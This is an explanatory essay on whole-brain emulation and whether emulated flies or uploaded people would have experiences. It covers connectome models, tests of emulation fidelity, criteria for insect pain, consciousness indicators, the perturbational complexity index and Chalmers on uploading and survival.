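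The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that the activity combines. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, the activity has one dimension, and recording one neuron reveals a lot about the others.

This is encouraging for emulating large brains, but the activity of a brain that is seeing, remembering and planning at once may have many dimensions. The student's task was also easier than modelling a real brain, because its teacher was the same kind of simplified network. A real brain may contain signals that the student's equations leave out.

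### Signals missing from the worm's map

The worm *C. elegans* has such signals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons activate when light hits them and glow more brightly while active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first, directly or through other neurons.

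The team then predicted the same responses from the connectome, using a standard model that accounts for indirect routes. Pairs for which the model predicted a strong response tended to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, though, the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time (*R*<sup>2</sup> was below zero). The fit was still poor when they let an algorithm choose the best strength and sign for every known connection, so the map was missing more than the strengths of its synapses.

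Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should not have responded. These responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, and some of these signals take less than a second.

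The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain crawls much more slowly than normal worms, so its signals may be unusual. Neuropeptides also diffuse easily across such a small animal and might carry fast signals less well in a mammal's brain.

The atlas shows that the connectome does not determine the worm's activity, but it doesn't show that a model must include molecules. Randi and colleagues also used their measured responses to predict which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were more accurate than those based on wiring, even though they used only how each neuron responds to each of the others, with no molecular detail. Much of the worm's activity may be describable at the level of neurons if researchers measure the interactions instead of inferring them from anatomy. Measuring them is a lot of work, and Boyden and Kording (2026), in *Whole-brain,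 bottom-up neuroscience*, expect a whole-worm model to require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, as well as data from many animals.

### Different parameters, same rhythm

A circuit's activity doesn't always depend on the exact properties of its parts. The pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters, produces a steady rhythm that moves the stomach. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of this circuit from the neuroscientist Eve Marder's research. The models have completely different ion channel and synapse properties but fire in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm despite differences in the underlying circuit.

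Larger circuits can be just as flexible. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* reports 47 workable models of the dentate gyrus, a brain region that helps keep similar memories apart. Four of them had similar activity and performed about equally well despite enormous differences in synaptic strength. In one of the four, a whole class of neurons never fired.

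An emulation might therefore reproduce a circuit's normal activity without copying every channel and synapse exactly. But matching the activity doesn't show that a model has the right parts, and two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently to a drug or to heat. Normal variation between animals also makes it unlikely that experience requires one exact set of channel and synapse strengths, though it could still require ion channels of some kind.

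### A test for whether one level is enough

Modellers can make the idea of a sufficient level more precise with the concept of closure. A coarse description is closed if its present state predicts its next state as well as the full details would. Let *x*(*t*) be the full state of a system and *y*(*t*) the coarse description of it. The information that the coarse description is missing is

*L* = *H*(*y*(*t*+1) | *y*(*t*)) − *H*(*y*(*t*+1) | *x*(*t*))

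Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the next coarse state when we know only the present coarse state, and the second is our uncertainty about it when we know everything about the present state. If *L* = 0, the description is informationally closed.

Suppose that a neuron either fires (*s* = 1) or stays silent (*s* = 0), and that a molecule inside it is either present (*m* = 1) or absent (*m* = 0). The neuron fires at the next step only if it is silent now and the molecule is present:

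*s*(*t*+1) = (1 − *s*(*t*)) · *m*(*t*)

The coarse description includes only *s*. How much it misses depends on how the molecule behaves.

| The molecule | What the neuron does | Missing information, *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Is always present | Fires at every other step | 0 bits |
| Comes and goes at random, with a fresh coin flip at each step | Fires irregularly | 0.67 bits |
| Is present for a whole run or absent for a whole run, with equal chances | Fires at every other step, or never | 0.69 bits |

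In the second case, the neuron is silent two thirds of the time. After each silent step, an observer who can't see the molecule has to guess the result of a coin flip, which is one bit of uncertainty, so *L* = 2/3. In the third case, the neuron is silent three quarters of the time, and the chance that it fires after a silent step is one third. That is 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so *L* = 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69.

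These two cases are missing almost the same information, but the remedies differ. If the molecule comes and goes at random, a program can replace it with a random number generator. The result won't match the real neuron spike for spike, but it will be something the neuron might have done, which is enough to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard. If the molecule stays present or absent, random numbers would make the simulated neuron fire irregularly, which the real one never does, so the program needs one more variable to record whether the molecule is there. Hunger could work like this in an animal, as a slow chemical state that changes how neurons respond for hours.

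The first case shows why a stricter test is also useful. Spikes alone predict the next spike perfectly, so *L* = 0. But if an experimenter removed the molecule, the neuron would fall silent, and nothing in the coarse description would explain why. A description passes the stricter test, and is causally closed in the interventional sense, if any two full states that match at the coarse level have the same coarse future (or the same probabilities of each future), even when an experimenter forces the system into one of them. An emulation that passed only the first test might behave normally but respond incorrectly to a simulated drug.

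### Spikes and molecules

To run the test on a brain, researchers would predict its next spikes from earlier spikes and sensory input, then check whether adding molecular measurements improves the prediction. Nobody can yet measure the spikes and molecules of a whole brain together, and partial recordings leave the answer open. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) analysed 160 cells in a salamander's retina and found that their dependencies on one another explained about 30 percent of the variability in their firing. The other 70 percent might come from unrecorded cells, light or molecules.

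*Is the mind a program?*, a forum post, argues that spikes would fail the test. Its reasons resemble Seth's: a brain never needs to run another brain's program, keeping software separate from hardware would take energy, and evolution tends to build new functions out of whatever is available. The post's main example is ATP, the cell's energy supply, which breaks down into a substance that quiets neurons and seems to make animals sleepy. If an emulation has to include ATP, it may also have to include whatever affects ATP, and so on, until no computer on Earth could run it.

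Commenters replied that many of these influences may be noise or may have a simple substitute. One expected a practical simulation to behave no more strangely than he does when very short of sleep. The post's author answered that the claim in dispute was that a simulation would have *the same* experience as the brain, not just a similar one. Another commenter pointed out that even a laptop isn't a perfectly closed system, since a loose wire can change what it does.

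The post argues convincingly that many molecules affect spikes, but we can't infer from this how much detail an emulation needs. Sleepiness builds up over hours, so a program might track it with a few slowly changing concentrations instead of billions of molecules. The post's argument is stronger if many fast molecular processes affect one another in ways that averages can't capture. Neuropeptides in the worm can act quickly, but Randi and colleagues could still describe their effects from neuron to neuron.

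Suppose spikes turned out to be closed, meaning that earlier spikes predict later ones, apart from some noise. A spiking model, level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, could then reproduce the brain's firing, including the firing behind everything a person says about their experiences. Chalmers would have good reason to think nothing relevant was missing. Someone who believes experience depends on molecules could still hold that view, but would have to accept that the molecular differences never affect what anyone says about experience. The result also wouldn't settle which scale matters under integrated information theory, which selects the scale with the most integrated information rather than the one that best predicts itself.

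If earlier spikes were not enough to predict later ones, modellers would need to add whatever was missing to get the behaviour right. That still wouldn't show that experience depends on the addition. Body temperature affects neurons, for example, but few people think that experience consists of having a temperature.

### Memories in a preserved brain

An emulation of a particular person also needs that person's memories. Long-term memories can survive operations in which doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. These memories therefore cannot depend on continuous activity, and something in the brain's structure must preserve them.

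Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists what that structure is. The 312 respondents included 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 people who had submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference, and 230 of them completed the survey. Several questions concerned an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, first fixed chemically and then stored at low temperature.

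| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, not molecular or subcellular details | 70.5% agreed |
| One could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| The preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some memories | Median probability 41% |
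| One could in theory emulate the brain from its structure and recordings of other animals of the species | Median probability 40% |
| One could in theory do so with recordings from the same animal's brain cells | Median probability 62% |

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. Answers about decoding memories clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median. Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and positions of at least some individual biomolecules. This is compatible with the 70.5 percent figure, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on the receptor proteins in it.

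The rise from 40 to 62 percent fits the finding that a few recordings can determine much of what wiring alone does not. To emulate a person, though, someone would have to make those recordings while the person was alive. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

Only 12.1 percent of the invited specialists and 7.3 percent of the conference group replied, so the results may not represent the field. The invitation did not mention emulation, which reduces the chance that enthusiasts replied at a higher rate than others. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined a successful emulation by its internal causal structure and its behaviour, so the probabilities are not direct estimates of whether an emulation would feel anything.

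### Choosing the level of detail by testing

Linssen and Koene propose testing how much detail an emulation needs. Modellers would build several versions, compare each with the original brain or person, and weigh accuracy against the computation required. For example, they could test the length of the time steps in which a simulation advances. Halving their length roughly doubles the computation, but steps that are too long make simulated neurons fire in sync when real ones wouldn't. Modellers can shorten the steps until this false synchrony disappears.

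Some proposed tests compare neural activity, such as firing rates, the gaps between spikes, correlations between neurons, and responses to stimulation. Others compare mental abilities, such as attention. In one standard attention test, a person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink's colour. Testers would also check personal memories, because synapses missing from a brain scan might leave an emulation with amnesia.

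The tests should check whether an emulation matches the original person, so an accurate emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene suggest running the tests soon after uploading, because life without the old body could change someone's personality and goals, and testers might mistake such a change for a copying error. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to include or how close a match is good enough.

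The choice of tests can greatly affect which parts of a model seem necessary. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation of fly walking in which an earlier team had found a 148-neuron circuit that maintains the rhythm. They confirmed that the circuit was enough for that task, and that it stopped working if they removed any one of its three interneurons, which link the inputs to the motor neurons. They then searched for small circuits for two different tasks. Excluding the fixed input and output neurons, the best circuits for the two tasks used 11 neurons in total and shared only three. These results concern the number of neurons in a simulation, not the detail inside each one, but the same problem could arise with detail, because a process that looks unnecessary in an attention test might matter for grief or sleep.

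More tests would reduce that risk, but they could detect only losses that affect brain activity or behaviour. If experience depends on a process that affects neither, modellers seeking the cheapest version that passes the tests would have reason to omit it. Linssen and Koene expect companies to compete on the cost of running emulations, and want legal standards to recommend a minimum set of tests. Such standards could protect customers from memory loss or poor reasoning, but a company could meet them and still sell an emulation that felt nothing, unless functionalists are right that this cannot happen.

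## What could count as evidence that an emulation has experiences

Researchers have ways to judge whether an animal feels pain and whether a model matches the animal's brain, but almost no way to test whether reproducing the brain's organisation is enough for experience. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about this last question.

### Behaviour and self-report

We usually find out what people experience by asking them. Suppose that a faithful emulation of a human brain, connected to a loudspeaker, complains that its back hurts. By Bayes' rule, the complaint changes the odds that the emulation has experiences as follows:

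odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(complaint | experience) / *P*(complaint | no experience)

Functionalists expect the emulation to feel pain and to complain about it. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) and biological naturalists expect it to feel nothing, but to complain anyway if it processes information as the original brain did. The complaint is then equally likely whether or not the emulation feels pain, so it is not evidence either way. If the emulation said that it felt nothing, its makers would look for a copying error, because the original person would not have said so.

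Correct behaviour would still count against some objections. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts fourteen objections to digital consciousness by the level at which they apply. Three concern what a computer can do: experience might need an ability that no computer has, a coupling with the environment that no computer can approximate, or a computation too complex to run in practice. A human emulation that behaved correctly would count heavily against all three. It would also count against Kleiner and Ludwig's premise that experience changes what a brain does in ways that existing science fails to predict. Behaviour has no bearing on seven of the other objections, which concern the machine's physical make-up.

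An emulation's reports would be better evidence of experience than a chatbot's. A chatbot may talk about feelings only because it learned from human writing, whereas an emulation would talk about them because of processes copied from a brain that had feelings. This difference matters a great deal to a functionalist, but someone who thinks those processes produce feelings only in living tissue or on the right hardware can accept the difference and still deny that the emulation feels anything.

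Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, argue for giving behaviour more weight as evidence of consciousness. They argue that scientists never observe consciousness in other people, but infer it because it helps to explain and predict what people do. On their principle, we should attribute consciousness to a machine if doing so helps to explain and predict what it does. They set aside the hypothetical machine that looks up every reply in a giant table, because nobody could build one.

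Under Palminteri and Wu's principle, a good human emulation would very likely count as conscious. But they accept computational functionalism, and they disagree with researchers who require evidence of particular computations inside a machine before calling it conscious. An emulation has the brain's computations by design, so it would pass either test. Neither test gives an opponent of functionalism a reason to change their mind.

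### Pain in insects

A fly can't report anything, so evidence about its experiences has to come from its brain and behaviour. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pain, an unpleasant feeling, from nociception, the unconscious detection and avoidance of harm. When you touch a hot stove, your spinal cord pulls your hand away before you feel anything. An animal that recoils from heat may have a reflex like this without feeling pain.

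In 2020 the British government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch to lead a study of which animals are sentient. His team developed eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are neurons that detect harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Neural pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or similar drugs change how it responds to harm.
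5. It weighs avoiding harm against other needs, such as food.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with other things.
8. It seeks out painkillers when injured.

The study led Britain to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in a 2022 law. That year, a group including Birch applied the criteria to insects. *Six-legged suffering* (Ireland, 2025) reports that adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight criteria, more than some of the animals the law covers. The group called this "strong evidence for pain". An unmet criterion often reflects a lack of good studies rather than a negative result.

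Other evidence in favour is that fruit flies can enter states that make them respond more pessimistically to ambiguous signals. Researchers use similar tests to study mood in rats. Flies also show behaviour that looks like play. Their small brain size is a weak objection, since a lobster may have only about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly.

Evidence for the last criterion is missing. Fruit flies will take alcohol and other drugs, but those experiments used healthy flies. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a review, found evidence in insects for each of its six behavioural criteria but none that they prefer painkillers. Such a preference would be especially strong evidence of pain, because an animal with only reflexes would have no obvious reason to dull them.

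In an influential 1984 paper, the entomologist C. H. Eisemann pointed to insects that seem to ignore severe injuries, such as male mantids that go on mating while the female eats them. The biologist Meghan Barrett replies that people report such cases because they are unusual, and that more studies find that injured insects become less active. An ant also weighs only a few milligrams, so it can walk on a broken leg more easily than a horse can.

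Objections based on the fly's brain are harder to dismiss. The biologist Shelley Adamo argued in 2019 that human pain depends on a network linking emotion, memory and self-awareness, and that insects show little sign of a comparable one. Researchers have since found connections between the regions of the fly's brain that process harmful stimuli, and Adamo accepts that a less integrated circuit might support a modest kind of pain.

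In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue that a brain must predict its own processing of a stimulus to experience it. They argue that this prediction takes several layers of specialised circuits, and conclude that the fruit fly lacks them. A complete connectome makes it easier to check whether the fly has these circuits, but it can't establish that experience requires them, and many theories of consciousness have no such requirement.

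Whether flies feel pain is a serious open question. Meeting the criteria makes pain more probable mainly because similar abilities and brain structures accompany pain in humans. Birch has proposed a way to strengthen that inference. In humans, experimenters can "mask" a stimulus so that a person processes it without consciously seeing it, and some abilities then disappear. If the same abilities also appeared and disappeared together in insects, that would be stronger evidence of experience than meeting a checklist of criteria alone.

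### Checking the fly models

The eight criteria can also be applied to the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, including the version in Eon's simulated body.

| Criterion | In the fly model |
|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Mostly missing, because the map stops at the neck and leaves out most sensory neurons of the legs and body |
| Regions that combine the senses | Present in the wiring, but nobody has checked how they behave |
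| Pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Incomplete |
| Drugs change responses to harm | No, because the model has no drug receptors |
| Weighs harm against other needs | Partly similar for taste, but the model has no needs |
| Flexible self-protection | No, because the body can't be injured |
| Learns from harm | No, because the synapses never change |
| Seeks painkillers when injured | No |

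The only criterion the model clearly meets is anatomical, and a copy of the connectome stored on a disk and never run would meet it too. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system does even worse because it covers only motion vision. Adding the nerve cord from the male fly's connectome would help with the criteria on nociceptors and their pathways, but not with those on drugs, injury or learning.

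Some of the model's behaviour resembles the criteria more than one might expect. For example, its Ir94e neurons suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, which looks like a trade-off between an unpleasant taste and the value of the food. But a feeding circuit that combines excitation and inhibition is enough to produce this result, and the model has no hunger to trade off against the taste.

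Eon's fly also grooms its antennae. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reports that real bees groomed an antenna after experimenters touched it with a hot probe, and counts this grooming as its fifth criterion. The movements look alike, but a ready-made controller produces the fly's grooming.

A programmer could easily fill the gaps in the table by giving the simulated fly a damage score, a rule for learning from damage and a virtual painkiller that it seeks when the score is high. Many video game characters already do something similar. Meeting a criterion is therefore much weaker evidence when somebody designed the system to meet it than when the behaviour comes from copied circuits that researchers have checked against the animal.

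Even then, the three views disagree about what the result means. Functionalists would treat such a match as evidence that the model has some of the organisation behind the animal's experiences. A biological naturalist can treat all eight criteria as evidence of experience in a living fly without accepting any of them as evidence in its copy. Supporters of IIT would say the criteria don't show whether the computer running the copy has experiences.

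### Indicators from theories of consciousness

Researchers who study AI often examine a system's internal workings instead. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published a list of fourteen "indicators", properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. The indicators come from leading scientific theories of consciousness (Simon and Long 2023, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*). According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, so a workspace that does this is an indicator. Others concern feedback between stages of perception and the ability to monitor one's own mental states.

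The list can't show that software is capable of experience, because it takes for granted that the right computation is enough. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that the report assumes this view, called computational functionalism, without arguing for it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe both the report and a further account of the method by Butlin and colleagues (2025) as depending on philosophical assumptions such as computational functionalism. Meeting many indicators therefore raises the probability of experience *if* the right computation is enough.

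We also learn less from applying the indicators to an emulation than to a chatbot. Nobody knows in advance whether a chatbot has a global workspace, but a faithful copy of a human brain has one if the brain does, along with every other computational property relevant to the theories. It would therefore pass without anyone deciding which theory is right. The indicators are more useful for a fly, where they could help show whether the animal has the kind of processing that some theories require and whether a simplified model has lost it.

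Chandaria and colleagues try to avoid assuming functionalism. Their 14 authors include both Seth and Shanahan, who disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. They describe a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living thing, and its relation to its environment. Functionalists look mainly at the computations, supporters of IIT at the causal structure and biological naturalists at the living organism. The probability that a system is conscious is then a weighted average:

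*P*(*C* | *E*) = Σ *P*(*L** = *i*) · *P*(*C<sub>i</sub>* | *E*)

*P*(*L** = *i*) is the probability that level *i* is the one that matters. *P*(*C<sub>i</sub>* | *E*) is the probability, given the evidence *E*, that the system has what experience requires at that level. The evidence consists of 37 indicators, which the researchers mark as present or absent.

They work through the example of a fly, using inputs they describe as fabricated. The result is 0.913 with equal weight on all five levels, 0.841 with most of the weight on behaviour and computation, and 0.976 with most of it on the organism and its environment.

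These figures wouldn't carry over to an emulated fly, because most of the real fly's score comes from being alive and having a body. The model also passes evidence from one level to another. Its default setting gives a system an 80 percent chance of having what one level requires if it has what the next, more detailed level requires, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Suppose that a fly certainly meets the requirements for a living organism. Leaving other evidence aside, the probability that it meets those for causal structure is 0.8, and the probability that it meets those for computation is

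0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An emulation that fails the requirements for a living organism gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The model therefore starts with very different estimates of whether the emulation and the original have the right computations, even if they carry out exactly the same ones. This is reasonable for an unfamiliar AI system, whose computations are hard to identify, but it is a mistake for a faithful copy. Anyone using the model for emulations would have to add the fact that the copy's computations match the original's.

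### The perturbational complexity index

Some patients with severe brain injuries can't move or speak but may still be conscious. Doctors can test for this with the perturbational complexity index, the measure behind the magnetic-pulse test that supporters of IIT cite. It works like this:

1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the brain.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads.
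3. A program makes a table with a 1 wherever and whenever the pulse clearly changed the activity, and a 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression algorithm measures how hard the table is to shorten, and the result becomes a score from about 0 to 1.

A repetitive pattern is easy to compress. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm splits the string 0101010101010101 into only three pieces, because after "0" and "1" the rest repeats what came before. It splits the equally long string 0001101001000101 into six. The score is low if the pulse affects only a small area or sets off the same simple wave everywhere, and high if many areas respond in different ways.

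Researchers set the index's threshold for consciousness at 0.31, using people already known to be conscious or unconscious. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) used earlier data from 15 volunteers under anaesthesia. Those given propofol or xenon scored low and remembered nothing afterwards. Those given ketamine were just as unresponsive, but they scored above the threshold and reported dreams on waking. The index therefore seems to track experience rather than responsiveness.

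A score is harder to interpret when the patient cannot say whether they were conscious. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports scores for 24 people with brain injuries. Of the 12 who showed minimal signs of consciousness, 11 scored above the threshold, as did 4 of the 11 who showed no signs. Those 4 may have been conscious, but no independent test could confirm it.

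Simulations can reproduce some of these results. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) presents a 68-region model of the human brain. Equations describe the average activity of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each region, and the connections between regions come from a map of the brain's large fibre bundles. To imitate propofol, which prolongs inhibition, the researchers lengthened the decay of inhibitory signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds. They also made neurons less responsive after firing, and used a much stronger version of this change to imitate deep sleep.

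They then stimulated one region and calculated the index, 60 times for each condition. As in people, the simulated brain scored higher when awake than in sleep or anaesthesia. The exact scores did not match those in people, and the order was wrong for ketamine. The model represents ketamine and xenon as the same kind of drug and produces a low score for both, whereas people under ketamine score high.

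Breyton and colleagues varied the connection strength in a model with 84 regions. At one intermediate strength, a pulse could raise the complexity of the activity to about five times its usual level. When the connections were much weaker or stronger, the pulse made little difference. Their simulated index is calculated relative to the model's activity without a pulse, so it can't be compared with the 0.31 threshold for patients.

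Hardly anyone would conclude that the 68-region model wakes up when someone changes the decay of its inhibitory signals. It has no individual neurons, senses or memories. If a model this crude can match the waking pattern, then a system can match it while doing little of what a brain does, so a match is poor evidence that the system has experiences.

The index may not measure the same thing outside the brain. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) applied a similar measure to artificial agents and found that it sometimes ranked them the wrong way round. Tighter links between an agent's parts could lower the score by making the parts behave alike, and disorderly activity could raise it. The threshold of 0.31 comes from living human brains, and nobody has calibrated it for anything else.

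Researchers who apply the perturbational complexity index to an emulation must also decide what to measure. A functionalist would want them to disturb the simulated neurons and record the simulated response. Someone who accepts integrated information theory would object that the theory applies to the physical machine, so the researchers should disturb the transistors. A biological naturalist would say that the index distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in creatures that can have experiences, but doesn't show which things can have them.

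The index would still be a useful test of accuracy. If an emulation of a healthy person scored in the range for deep sleep while supposedly awake, it would not be an accurate copy.

### Replacing part of a living brain

Another approach relies on reports from a person known to be conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test", in which surgeons use a silicon chip to replace a small part of a person's brain that normally contributes to experience, such as an area for vision. The person then reports whether anything is missing from their experience. If half of their visual field went blank and no improvement to the chip restored it, that would suggest that silicon can't do what the tissue did. If nothing went missing, Schneider would count this as evidence that silicon can support experience.

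Schwitzgebel's objection to relying on the patient's reports in the fading qualia argument also applies here. If the chip sends the right signals, the person will say that everything looks normal, even if some experience has been lost. If the person does notice a gap, the chip must be sending different signals, and a functionalist can attribute the gap to that difference. The test would show whether engineers can copy the function of brain tissue, but functionalists and their opponents could both accept either result.

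A simpler worry is that a chip in the visual system might just pass information to living tissue that does all the experiencing. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear, but nobody thinks the implants themselves hear anything.

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a larger replacement, partly to deal with this. Each hemisphere of the brain mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, and thick bundles of fibres connect the hemispheres. Some researchers believe that cutting these fibres leaves a patient with two separate streams of experience, so each hemisphere may be able to support experience by itself. Watanabe would connect a living hemisphere to an artificial one through the same fibres. He argues that if the person then saw one complete visual field, the artificial hemisphere must be contributing experiences of its own, because the living one doesn't receive enough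 visual detail through the fibres to produce the missing side alone.

This is a better test than one using a single chip, because the artificial part is large enough to be a plausible subject of experience. It also keeps a living hemisphere that can report its own experiences, but those reports depend on the signals it receives. An artificial hemisphere with no experiences could send the same signals, and the living one would then report seeing both sides. People also tend to overestimate how much detail they see at the edges of their vision, so a feeling of seeing a complete scene isn't good evidence that the detail is there.

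A supporter of IIT might predict that half of the visual field would vanish if the artificial hemisphere ran on an ordinary computer. But on that view, the living hemisphere would still report the whole field as long as it received the right signals. All three main views therefore predict that the patient would say the same things after a successful operation.

### Schwitzgebel's scepticism

Schwitzgebel doubts that any method will settle such questions in time. He expects people to build thousands or millions of AI systems that may or may not be conscious before anyone knows how to tell. He lists ten features that every possible experience might have, though nobody knows which ones it must have. One is "luminosity", which means that a creature having an experience is at least in a position to know about it. Others are unity, and access, meaning that the experience is available for reasoning,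 memory or speech. Schwitzgebel then argues:

1. Looking inward or analysing the concept of consciousness can't show which of the ten features are essential.
2. Scientific research can't show it in the near future either.
3. If none of these methods can show it, we will not know whether AI systems are conscious.

His best reason for the first step is that you can't infer from the experiences you know about that all experiences are knowable, since you would never notice any unknowable ones. He compares that inference to visiting a masonic lodge and concluding that everyone is a freemason. Even if all human experiences shared a feature, a snail or a machine might have experiences without it.

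In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) traces this uncertainty to deep disagreement about how to test for artificial consciousness, since different theories point to different markers. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?*, a critique of the indicator method, argues that every marker used for humans or animals is absent, ambiguous or question-begging in AI.

Part of Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't apply to a faithful human emulation. We wouldn't need to know whether unity or access is essential to consciousness, because the emulation would have whatever unity and access the person's brain had. In this respect, it is a much easier case than an unfamiliar AI system. But the sampling problem still arises in another form, because every creature we know to be conscious is alive.

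The ten features matter as much for a fly as they do for AI. If experience requires luminosity, for instance, an animal that can't represent its own states in any way has no experiences to copy, however good the emulation is.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion seems right for the near future, at least if "know" means having evidence that would persuade a reasonable opponent. Some answers are still more likely than others. Current fly models lack so much of what flies do that, on almost any view, they are unlikely to have experiences.

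### A worked example for a simulated fly

One way to combine the evidence is to estimate a probability for each of the three conditions an emulation must meet to inherit an animal's experiences, then multiply the estimates. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) gives a simple example for AI, with a 30 to 50 percent chance that computational functionalism is true and the same chance that a given system has the right features. If the second estimate assumes that functionalism is true, the chance that both hold is 9 to 25 percent.

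The numbers below are made up to show how the calculation works. They are for a hypothetical faithful emulation of a fly, run on an ordinary computer, and each one assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| | Functionalist | Supporter of IIT | Biological naturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies have experiences | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| The right organisation, simulated on an ordinary computer, is enough | 95% | 1% | 2% |
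| This model has that organisation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **The model has experiences** | **38%** | **0.7%** | **1.1%** |

The functionalist is unsure whether flies have experiences because their brains may lack some computation that experience needs. The supporter of IIT is more confident that they do, since under IIT even quite simple systems can have experiences, but almost rules out experience in a simulation on an ordinary computer. If the same emulation ran on a neuromorphic chip with a suitable physical structure, that 1 percent might rise to 50 percent, and the result would be 36 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

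Someone unsure which view is right can take a weighted average of the results. With a 50 percent chance for functionalism and 25 percent for each of the others, the answer is 0.5 × 38 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1.1, or about 19 percent. Averaging each row first gives 65 percent, 48 percent and 80 percent, which multiply to about 25 percent. That is too high because, in this example, the people most confident that flies feel something also deny that a program could.

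The 80 percent figure should be far lower for the model by Shiu and colleagues, because the model leaves out so much of the fly. If the figure is 1 percent, the functionalist's answer drops to about 0.5 percent and the average to 0.24 percent. Even a functionalist certain that flies have experiences would put this model's chance of having them below 1 percent.

Whether the existing model has experiences depends mostly on how much of the fly's organisation it has, and better recordings from living flies could improve that estimate. For a faithful emulation, the main question is whether organisation is enough for experience, and no experiment described so far would do much to narrow the gap between the 95 percent and 1 percent figures.

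## Uploading a person: experience and survival

People who want to upload themselves hope to wake up inside the computer. For that to happen, the upload must have experiences and be the same person as the original. Chalmers (2014) treats these as separate questions in *Mind Uploading*, and in some cases the answers differ.

Suppose Chalmers had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences but would be a different person, and if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would be at most some consolation to him. An upload could likewise have a full mental life without being the person it came from.

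If biological theories of identity are right, a person could also survive without having experiences. These theories hold that a person is a human organism and exists for as long as that organism lives, even in a vegetative state. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons with chips, one at a time, and leave the rest of the body alone. Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that, on the standard biological theory, the patient can survive this because the organism does. If biological naturalists are also right that chips can't support experience, the patient is still the same person but no longer has any experiences.

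### Destructive, gradual and non-destructive uploading

Chalmers describes three main ways to upload someone:

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the data into a simulation. Researchers already make connectomes in much this way.
- **Gradual uploading.** Tiny robots replace the neurons one at a time, as in the fading qualia argument. They might send the processing to an outside computer by radio.
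- **Non-destructive uploading.** The robots, or a very fine brain scanner, record everything but leave the brain intact. No such scanner exists.

He also considers rebuilding dead people from records such as brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories of them. He thinks a superintelligent AI might get close to a functional copy this way. He hopes his own writing about uploading will lead somebody to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

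Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading is death and another that it is survival. The pessimistic argument starts from a non-destructive upload of a man called Dave. Afterwards, BioDave has the original brain and DigiDave runs on a computer, and both are conscious.

1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the process destroys it.
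3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

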